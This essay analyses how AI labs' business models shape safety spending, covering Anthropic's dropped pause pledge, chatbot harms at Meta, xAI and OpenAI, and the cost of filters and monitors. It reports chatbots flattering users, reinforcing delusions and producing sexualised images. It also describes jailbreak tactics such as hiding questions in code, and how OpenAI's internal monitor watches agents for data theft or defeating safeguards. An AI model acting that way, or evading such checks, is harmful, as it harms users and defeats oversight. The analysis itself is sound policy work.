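On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause, whatever other companies did, if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and safety goals that it calls nonbinding. The policy also turns certain safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

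Kaplan's reason is almost the same as the one in the race models, where a company wants to stop only if its rivals do. A company that only wanted to keep its premium would also give this reason. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors that month.

Anthropic has kept to the new position since. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June that the world should keep the option of slowing down, but that Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did so too. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that any real slowdown had to apply to the whole industry.

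### Clauses about what rivals do

Other safety frameworks contain a milder form of the same idea. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it promised to stay more protective than the other developer. Even before 2026, Anthropic's policy had a similar clause that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

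A lab with such a clause can promise more at the start, because it won't have to keep an expensive promise alone. The clause might also deter a rival from skimping on safety, if the rival expects to lose its advantage as soon as others do the same. But it may also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Open models are about three months behind the frontier, so a developer that ignores safeguards could match a new frontier model in about that time, and the original lab could then argue that its own safeguards no longer made much difference.

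OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the rival limits how far this can go, but nothing comparable limits speed. A lab that is slightly more careful than a reckless competitor may still be moving as fast as it can.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the organisers objected to Anthropic warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that they cited its February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic's standing answer to the criticism about pausing is Kaplan's argument that a lab that stops alone only hands the lead to others.

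Twelve days later, Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. OpenAI had already paused training in August.

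These steps don't fit a simple picture of a company protecting its quality premium. None of Anthropic's rivals had agreed to wait too, so under the assumptions of the example at the start of this section, a six-week delay would have cost it $3 billion. The real cost may be much lower, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and smaller-scale research continued during the delay. An announcement like this might also reassure regulators and some customers shortly before the company sold shares.

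In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its forecasters' median estimate was two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. If so little of the delay carries through to later models, Anthropic probably gave up little of its lead but also gained little time for safety research.

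The effect of the 14-day wait is easier to estimate. If a lab finished a new frontier model every 60 days, and each one sped up research by 20% compared with the model before, waiting 14 days to use each model would make research about 4% slower on average. A rival that didn't wait would gain roughly two weeks a year.

In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require every frontier lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic adopted alone. The delay-cost argument predicts this difference, because a wait that every lab observes leaves Anthropic's lead intact.

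## When profit comes from distribution

A company that controls how people reach AI can keep many of its users even when a rival's model is just as good. It therefore loses less by delaying a release than a lab that depends on having the best model. But it may also lose little when its AI causes harm, if its users would stay anyway.

### Why people stay

Few people change default settings. Evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google showed that the company paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers, even though its search engine was already the most popular. An AI assistant that opens when someone presses a button on their phone has the same advantage.

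Bundling hides the price of an AI assistant, because an office that already pays for Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace gets Copilot or Gemini inside it and sees no separate bill. A lab without office software then has to persuade that office to pay for something it seems to have already.

Stored data makes it harder over time for customers to leave a lab. A chatbot keeps a person's old conversations and learns their preferences, while a business adds documents, instructions and routines that depend on one lab's product. Suppose a business spends $1 million a year on AI, and switching to an equally good rival would cost it $300,000 in staff time and retraining. If it plans three years ahead, its current lab can charge up to $100,000 a year more than the rival before switching would save money. The rival could still win the customer by covering the $300,000. Labs therefore give up some of the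 profit from lock-in by offering new customers discounts and free service.

People also get attached to a particular model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o until the company brought the old model back for paying customers.

### Subscriptions and advertisements

A subscription turns habit into a steady monthly payment. Advertising earns money from the much larger number of people who will never subscribe.

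In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on free ChatGPT accounts and its $8-a-month plan. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026). Google already earns advertising money from search, so it can keep Gemini free of ads for longer.

ChatGPT's ads reached a run rate of $1 billion a year in under 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is fast growth, but OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even if the ads had earned at the August pace since launch, they would have brought in only about $0.55 billion by the end of that month, and OpenAI would need nearly $2 billion more in the last four months of the year to meet its 2026 projection. The 2030 projection assumes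 2.75 billion weekly users, which works out to about $36 a year from each.

### The case for moving "up the stack"

Lock-in may matter more in future than it does now. In *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapur argued that labs are unlikely to make lasting profits by selling model output alone. They started from the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. If two companies make the same product at the same cost, either can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to the cost of making one more unit.

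They thought AI models came unusually close to meeting these conditions. At least three labs have similar models and similar costs, each can serve the whole world, and software that routes requests between labs makes switching easy. Builders of railways, telephone networks and airlines faced similar conditions, and most of the gains went to the businesses that used these services. Enterprise software companies did better, with gross margins of 75% or more for decades, because customers found it hard to leave.

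Narayanan and Kapur cited projections that the industry will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that investment in five years at a 5% net margin would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the top of that range is about a quarter of the world's annual economic output.

Labs can escape this problem by selling products and services built on top of the model. The most extreme version is the "digital worker", an AI agent that joins every team in a company and picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. The company can hardly dismiss the agent unless it can take that knowledge elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapur saw an early example in Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026.

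Parts of this forecast may prove wrong. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots did not create much lock-in, large buyers can insist on the right to move their data, and much of that data sits with older software companies such as Salesforce and SAP. The essay also acknowledges disagreement about the history. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of theirs at Princeton, blames regulation for the thin profits of railways and telephone companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis, meanwhile, expects scarce computing power to keep labs' margins high. Anthropic's high gross margin in 2026 doesn't disprove the forecast, which is about what happens once progress slows and the shortage ends.

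If Narayanan and Kapur are right, even Anthropic will come to depend on distribution. Its customers would then be slower to leave, both for a better model and after a safety failure.

### What a safety failure would cost

A user leaves after a failure only if the failure bothers them more than switching would. High switching costs therefore lower the share of its AI business that a company loses after a failure, which is part of λ in the spending rule set out earlier. On this reasoning, a lab whose users can't easily leave should spend less on safety.

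The opposite prediction is that these companies will invest more in safety because of their other businesses. An AI scandal could damage Alphabet's and Meta's huge advertising businesses, and both companies can delay a product because their users will stay. The table uses invented figures to compare these effects.

| Company | Value of AI business ($bn) | Share lost | Value of older business ($bn) | Share lost | Total loss ($bn) |
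|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lab whose customers move easily | 1,000 | 50% | 0 | – | 500 |
| Large company, older business unharmed | 500 | 10% | 3,000 | 0% | 50 |
| Large company, slight damage to older business | 500 | 10% | 3,000 | 2% | 110 |
| Large company, serious damage to older business | 500 | 10% | 3,000 | 20% | 650 |

With these figures, the large company has more to lose than the independent lab only if a failure destroys more than 15% of its older business. So the dispute is largely about how much of that business a failure would destroy. The cases below give some idea, though all involve harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

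### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. It showed LaMDA in May 2021 but let only limited groups try it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, CNBC reported that Google executives had defended this caution to staff by saying that wrong answers could damage the company's reputation. This fits the large-company prediction, because Google had a trusted search engine to protect and, before ChatGPT, no rival forcing it to hurry.

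Google's caution ended within weeks. *The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that managers had declared a "code red", and Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% in a day, a loss of about $100 billion. Some of that fall probably reflected fear that Microsoft, which was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, would take Google's users. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it.

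Google's patience thus lasted only while its distribution looked safe, as Arrow's argument about incumbents would suggest.

In two later episodes, Google responded faster to a failure that users saw than to one that few ordinary users would have noticed. In February 2024, users complained that Gemini was producing historically absurd pictures of people, and within days Google stopped it from generating images of people. In March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which a lab describes a model's testing and risks. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, but anyone could use the model, and about 60 British politicians later accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

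### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist, according to Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

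Senator Markey reminded Meta of his 2023 warning, in which he had asked for limits on minors' access to its chatbots. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), the chairman of a Senate subcommittee quickly announced an investigation and asked for every version of the rules.

In October, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) promised that Meta would let parents block AI characters (chatbots with invented personalities) and see what their children discussed with them. On 23 January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready. YPulse's *Meta is suspending teen’s access to AI characters* (2026) noted that Meta faced a trial in New Mexico the following week over social media addiction.

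Meta lost little by suspending this one feature, because teenagers could still use Instagram and Meta's general AI assistant. Character.AI, a smaller company, had far less room to withdraw its chatbots with personalities, because they were its main product. It faced a lawsuit in 2024 over a child's suicide, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle such cases, as American Bazaar (2026) reported. By October Character.AI was in bankruptcy, though the lawsuits may not have been the main cause.

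Bankruptcy can also undo safety measures. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the states' concern that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors.

Meta did have to pay for harm to children, but the case was about its older social media business rather than chatbots. On 26 August 2026, it settled with 51 US states and territories over the design of Instagram and Facebook. It accepted a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor. PPC Land (2026) calculated that the agreement requires payments of at least $12.2 billion and at most $17.2 billion. The maximum is slightly less than the $18 billion that Meta announced.

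Even the maximum, spread over ten years, is $1.7 billion a year. That is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and far below the 15% loss in the example above. Newsday (2026) reported that Meta's shares closed up about 1% that day, perhaps because investors had feared a larger penalty. The rise doesn't suggest that they thought the settlement threatened the business.

About $5 billion of the money depends partly on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits. If they do, the limits on Meta also become stricter. Meta (2026) said this was necessary because teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". If so, young users are not captive, and if only one company protects them, it loses some of their time to its rivals. Meta had an obvious interest in claiming this, but the states accepted terms that fit the claim. The agreement does not count AI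 chatbots as possible new competitors, so ChatGPT could take up many of those hours without having to adopt the same limits.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked xAI's Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced images of women and children undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. According to internal documents described by *The Washington Post*, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

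Distribution made the harm worse because Grok worked inside X, where users could make an image and post it publicly in the same place. Many victims had never used Grok, so they could not punish xAI by leaving.

Complaints from governments led X to make its first changes to Grok. In January 2026, X limited some image generation to paying subscribers, and later said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available. Removal would have been a severe penalty for a company that depends on distribution, because it would have cut off new users on almost every phone.

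The legal response has been slow. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit images on the platform. In July, Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reported that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, had since asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards. The European Commission's inquiry was still open in early December.

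European law already required X to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk assessment reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A company that chooses which products to include in its risk assessment can leave out the one that causes the most trouble.

Of these cases, Grok's best supports the prediction that captive users weaken safety. X also had less to lose with advertisers than most platforms, since Elon Musk had said in 2023 that its advertising revenue was down by about half. X's sales are a few billion dollars a year, so a fine of 10% of those sales alone would be a few hundred million. SpaceX, X's parent, stands to receive far more than that in rent from Anthropic.

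### ChatGPT's teenage users

OpenAI has no older business to protect, but it has more chatbot users than anyone else. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. In October, it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

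In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The company launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August, and eight more states sued on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits and an investigation by 42 states. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight new state suits share lawyers and long identical passages. They are therefore closer to one coordinated action than to eight independent judgements about the company.

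The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. They are using consumer protection law, as New Mexico did when it won $942 million from Meta, so the outcome may depend largely on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. OpenAI answered that its protections for young people lead the industry, and that states should make rules for every AI company.

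There is little sign that these cases drove users away. OpenAI's revenue kept growing fast, and ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, according to the states' complaints. Growth can hide departures, since new users may replace those who leave. But OpenAI and Meta both made their main changes after lawsuits and press coverage. For companies with strong distribution, the pressure to change seems to have come from courts and journalists rather than customers.

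### Does engagement work against users?

Advertising gives a lab a reason to want longer conversations. Suppose a message costs 0.3 cents to answer and the ads beside it earn 0.5 cents. A user who sends ten more messages a day adds $7.30 a year in profit. Ten extra messages a day from a subscriber cost the lab about $11 a year and earn nothing directly, though they may make that person less likely to cancel.

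OpenAI has promised not to act on this incentive. PPC Land quoted its statement that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and noted that every service funded by advertising eventually faces pressure to increase the time people spend on it. A company behind on its advertising forecast will feel that pressure sooner. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) also says that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers. That promise protects users from biased recommendations, but it would not stop a model from flattering them enough to keep them talking.

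The problem existed before ChatGPT carried ads. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Subscriptions and competition for users already gave OpenAI a commercial reason to seek users' approval.

The #Keep4o protests suggest that some of the users closest to leaving wanted a warmer, more agreeable model. By Spence's argument above, these marginal users have an outsized influence on what a company supplies. If agreeableness also harms a vulnerable minority, the company loses customers by reducing it, even when most users would be content with either version.

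Other incentives work in the opposite direction. When OpenAI announced its ads, it said it would not show them to users it believed were under 18, or beside conversations about sensitive subjects such as mental health, where most brands would not want to appear. A long conversation with a user it believes is under 18 therefore costs OpenAI money and earns it no advertising revenue, although that user may become a paying customer as an adult.

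Average use is weak evidence of whether a product causes harm. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* OpenAI's figure that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. If 95% of them spent 10 minutes and 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would still be 14.5 minutes. To find out whether engagement harms people, researchers would need data on the heaviest users and what happened to them afterwards, and labs hold most of that data.

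### From child protection to catastrophic risk

These cases mostly led companies to invest in safety measures that outsiders can see. Parents notice a time limit, advertisers notice what appears beside their brands, and lawyers can show a jury a harmful conversation. Courts can even set numerical targets for these measures, but nobody can write a similar target for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Meta, for example, must within a year use age checks that mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults if it buys the technology from another company, or 7% if it develops its own.

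Some of this work may still help with larger dangers. A system that detects users planning a shooting could also detect someone trying to make a biological weapon, and a company that has built age checks and teams to review dangerous accounts has some of what it needs to restrict other risky uses. But this work would not stop someone from stealing a model's weights or reveal whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

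Consumer protection law could cover more cases, because it penalizes companies for false claims about safety. If courts applied it to labs' statements about catastrophic risks, a lab that skipped tests it had promised would be liable even if no disaster followed. However, labs could most easily avoid that liability by promising less.

The October lawsuits already go beyond children. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports complaints about AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks. The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from building self-improving AI unless the company can make sure that such AI is aligned with what people value. A judge who granted that request would need a way to tell whether a model is aligned, and researchers do not have a reliable one.

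## When profit comes from selling inference

Safety filters and monitors run on the same kinds of chips as the model they check. For a company that earns its money by selling tokens, they are a production cost that recurs with every request. The company can afford this cost more easily when its margin is wide and less easily when chips are scarce.

### Three kinds of seller

A lab that sells access to its own model controls almost everything about it. It trains the model, writes the filters, sees the traffic and can close customers' accounts. Its name is on the product, so it also gets most of the blame when something goes wrong, as xAI did over Grok.

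A cloud company such as Amazon resells models that other companies trained. It controls the customer's account and the machines and can add its own filters, but it usually can't retrain the model. The public will mostly blame the lab for what the model does, though the cloud company has its own reputation for security to protect. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to create harmful images with OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service.

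A company that hosts open-weight models downloads weights that someone else published and sells the output. It decides how the model runs and which filters to add, but it can't control who else has the weights. Users it turns away can go to another host or rent chips and run the model themselves. If someone uses the model to commit a crime, news reports will probably name the developer rather than the host.

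Existing rules based on computing power don't cover hosts that train no models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and British guidance. All three apply to the compute used to train a model, and none creates a duty for inference.

### What a filter does to the margin

Suppose filters raise the cost of serving a model by 20%. A lab that spends $15 on serving for every $100 of sales, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, would spend $18, and its gross margin would fall from 85% to 82%. A host that spends $80 for every $100 of sales would spend $96, and its gross margin would fall from 20% to 4%. The filters would cut the lab's gross profit by 3.5% and the host's by 80%.

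Filters that added 25% to the cost of running the model would eliminate the host's profit, while the lab would still make money if the filters cost five times as much to run as the model.

OpenAI is somewhere between the two. Its internal "compute margin" is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users (Fortune, 2025). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*, this margin reached 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024. A 20% overhead on the cost of running models would lower it to 64%.

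To pass the cost on and keep its $20 of profit, the host would have to charge $116 instead of $100, and customers have little reason to pay 16% more when another host sells the same model without filters. If a law required filters everywhere, all hosts could raise their prices together. The lab would need to raise its price by only 3%, so the law would make open models more expensive relative to closed ones. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to support such a law, whatever they think about safety.

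### When chips are scarce

These figures assume that the seller can buy more compute to run the filters. In a shortage, the filters use chips that would otherwise have served customers. If each request takes 20% more compute, the same chips can handle only 83% as many requests (1/1.2), while their cost stays the same.

| For each dollar the seller spends on compute | Lab with an 85% margin | Host with a 20% margin |
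|---|---|---|
| Sales without filters | $6.67 | $1.25 |
| Profit without filters | $5.67 | $0.25 |
| Profit lost to filters if it can buy more chips | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Profit lost to filters if it can't | $1.11 | $0.21 |

The shortage hardly changes what filters cost the host, because the host earned so little on each chip anyway. For the lab, the cost is more than five times as high. Although the lab gives up more money to run the filters, it loses only a fifth of its profit, while the host loses five-sixths, so the lab can afford them far more easily.

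The actual loss would probably be smaller than $1.11, because the lab would turn away its least valuable requests first, such as those from free users. It could also postpone some checks until night, when fewer customers are waiting. But it couldn't postpone a filter that blocks answers before users see them.

A lab in this position has a strong reason to make its filters cheaper. When chips are scarce, cutting the overhead from 20% to 1% would raise its profit by about $1.05 for every dollar of compute, compared with 19 cents when chips are plentiful.

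### How cheap filters can be

Anthropic has published the overhead of several generations of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. That added cost would leave the host in the example with a margin of 1%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these costs had limited the system's use, and set out to reduce them. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question through long code, or to have the model answer in riddles that made no sense without the question. The researchers therefore first adopted a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into harmful and harmless) that read the question and answer together. It caught more of these attacks but cost about 50% more than the original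 system.

They then had a small classifier check every conversation and pass the most suspicious tenth to a larger one. The small classifier cost a third as much to run, so the average cost was 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of running the large one on everything. Together with newer models and faster software, this cut the overhead by a factor of 5.4.

The last step was to use probes, simple formulas that check for signs of harm in the numbers the model already calculates while writing its answer. Probes therefore cost almost nothing to run. The finished system cost less than a fortieth as much as the expensive classifier and flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

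If the expensive classifier added about 36% to serving costs (1.5 times the original 23.7%), the finished system adds about 0.9%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic tested its filters on different models. At 0.9%, even the low-margin host would keep a margin of just over 19%.

So running costs need not stop a host from using good filters, but the cost of developing them might. Developing them involves collecting examples of attacks, training the probes on each model and paying people to try to break the filters. If this cost $2 million per model, it would take 0.02% of revenue for a lab with $10 billion of sales from one model, but 40% for a host with $5 million of sales from the same model. These filters also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and other dangers, such as cyberattacks, need their own.

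### OpenAI's monitoring of its own research

The best-known overhead figure of 2026 is for monitoring models inside OpenAI, not customers' conversations. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after a security incident during testing, and described the change in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The system's detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute as a case becomes more serious. The investigators search the model's actions and any written reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. The system pages OpenAI's staff for the most serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work.

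OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It extended the requirement to all tool use for Astra, a more capable model that was then unreleased. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between types of work.

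The 20% therefore applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. The company didn't disclose how much of its compute that is. If it were a quarter of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, monitoring would cost $2.5 billion a year, or 5% of the total. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI treats the expense as an internal research cost and won't bill customers for it.

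The overhead is probably so much higher than for Anthropic's filters because those filters look for a few kinds of forbidden information in a conversation, while OpenAI's investigators may have to follow an agent through hours of work to tell whether it is breaking into something.

If OpenAI is short of chips, it has to take the compute for monitoring from other work. The company's newsletter post *pacing our model development* stressed that it had not paused products for customers, which suggests that most of this compute came from its researchers. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead for monitoring would reduce the monitored research by a sixth, and so delay it.

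### Should customers or research give up the compute?

OpenAI's choice is one of two that any lab has when it wants more compute for safety. The lab can serve its customers less or slow its capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to the race model described earlier, Gan (2026) asks which is better.

The model has a single lab, which starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. With that split, the period from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are illustrative and are the same as in the race model. A regulator can move compute into safety research as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months and no stage is delayed by more than a year.

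Taking compute from customers leaves research on schedule, while taking it from researchers preserves customers' current service but makes them wait longer for better models. Slower research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous step, but it also keeps the lab at each level of danger for longer. With Gan's figures, the benefit of the extra time is larger, so a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. Each percentage point of the lab's compute moved out of research delays the finish by about three days.

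Whether delaying research is worthwhile depends on whether the lab can use the research compute to serve customers once the research ends. If it can do so immediately, each day of delay loses it a lot of profit, and it is cheaper to give up some of the compute that serves customers now. If it can't, delay loses it little, and research should give up compute too. The answer changes when customers could use 63.5% of the lab's compute after the research ends.

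| Who gives up compute | Customers' maximum loss | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 75% |
| Customers, by the same share throughout | 11.5% | 58% |
| Customers, mostly at the start | 11.5% | 51% |
| Customers and research, if the lab can't convert research compute | 11.5% | 50% |
| Customers, mostly at the start | 69.1% | 30% |
| Customers and research, if the lab can convert all of it | 69.1% | 21% |
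| Customers and research, if the lab can't convert it | 69.1% | 14.5% |

When the sacrifice is small, its timing matters more than who makes it. In the best plan Gan found, over a third of all compute goes to safety research at the start, and the share returns to 5% halfway through. Customers lose less early on because models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips, and what researchers learn then protects against everything that follows. If the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

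If the sacrifice is large, research should also slow down, even if the lab can convert all its compute. Customers would have so little compute left that taking more from them would be very expensive.

The 63.5% threshold is fragile because it assumes that a customer who gets four times the service gets twice the value. If extra tokens lose value faster than that, or if research already uses more than about 64% of the lab's compute, the lab should always take the compute from research. Gan calculated from Anthropic's filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more suggests that the compute should come from research. However, that remainder also includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

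Gan also found that not knowing how productive safety research will be matters little, unless safety research also speeds up capability research. In that case, a fixed plan could leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than a plan made by someone who knew about the effect in advance.

The lab in this model has no profits to protect and does what the regulator decides. A real lab would probably choose differently. Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply, and that it prioritizes frontier research. Gan infers that the company values using a chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn from customers. If it could choose, such a lab would take compute for safety from its customers, while a regulator who counted the risk of catastrophe would take it from research. OpenAI's decision in August was closer to what the regulator would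 choose.

### One lab and several competing clients

Most businesses that buy tokens use them in products of their own. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers first, and the lab may not suffer at all. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines whether a lab would still pay to prevent such mistakes. In the model, one provider sells access to several competing client firms, and events happen in this order:

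1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting more training data.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add itself.
4. The clients compete for customers.

A client's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the client's own safety data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data suits each client's business less well than the client's own data. Mistakes cost b at the starting level of safety, and β measures how quickly data reduces this cost. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of mistakes. The cost a would remain even with a perfectly trained model.

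Tsoy worked backwards from the last step and found that each client has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. If the target is 100 units, the client adds 40 when the provider supplies 60, and 20 when the provider supplies 80. Until the provider exceeds the target, its extra work saves every client money but doesn't make the final product safer.

The provider can recover some of those savings through higher fees. Suppose five travel agencies compete, and safety training would save each of them $1 million. With equal bargaining power, the provider could raise its fees by half the savings, or $2.5 million in total. It would therefore refuse to do training that cost $3 million, even though the training would save the agencies $5 million. The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid for the training, but each bargains separately, after the provider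 has decided whether to do it.

The form of the fee also affects how much the provider invests in safety. In what Tsoy calls a subscription, the client pays a fixed fee and gets its tokens at cost. If the provider instead earns its profit through a higher price per token, each extra sale costs the client more, so the client sells less and loses business to its rivals. With five clients whose products are moderately similar, each dollar of profit the provider takes this way costs the client about $1.17. The provider could then recover only about $2.1 million of the $5 million, so it would invest less in safety than under a subscription. Anthropic's multi-year contracts, which combine cheaper tokens with a fixed minimum payment, are a step towards this kind of subscription.

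Competition pushes the agencies in the opposite direction. An agency with a safer chatbot takes customers from its rivals, so each agency invests more in safety than would be best for the agencies as a group. In the five-agency example, a reduction in one agency's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the whole industry. But competition also lowers the agencies' profits, and each agency's target falls as the number of rivals grows.

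The provider's margin has little effect on how much it invests in safety. If a rival lab or a free open-weight model appears, clients can demand lower fees, but Tsoy found that the provider invests just as much in safety as long as it remains in business. That investment depends on how much of the value of additional safety the provider can collect. Klein and Leffler argue that a high margin keeps a company honest. Tsoy's result differs because Tsoy assumes that clients know how safe the model is when they bargain over the fee. Margins matter more for safety work that clients can't see.

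### Minimum standards

Tsoy also looked at minimum safety standards for the clients' finished products and for the provider's model. A standard for the finished products has no effect if it is below the clients' existing target. If it is above the target, clients add more safety training, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A moderate standard for the provider's model can raise everyone's combined profits, because it makes the provider do safety work that its clients wanted but couldn't arrange to pay for. It makes the finished products safer only if the provider has to go beyond the clients' target, since otherwise the clients cut their own safety work by the same amount. If either standard is too strict, clients may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market.

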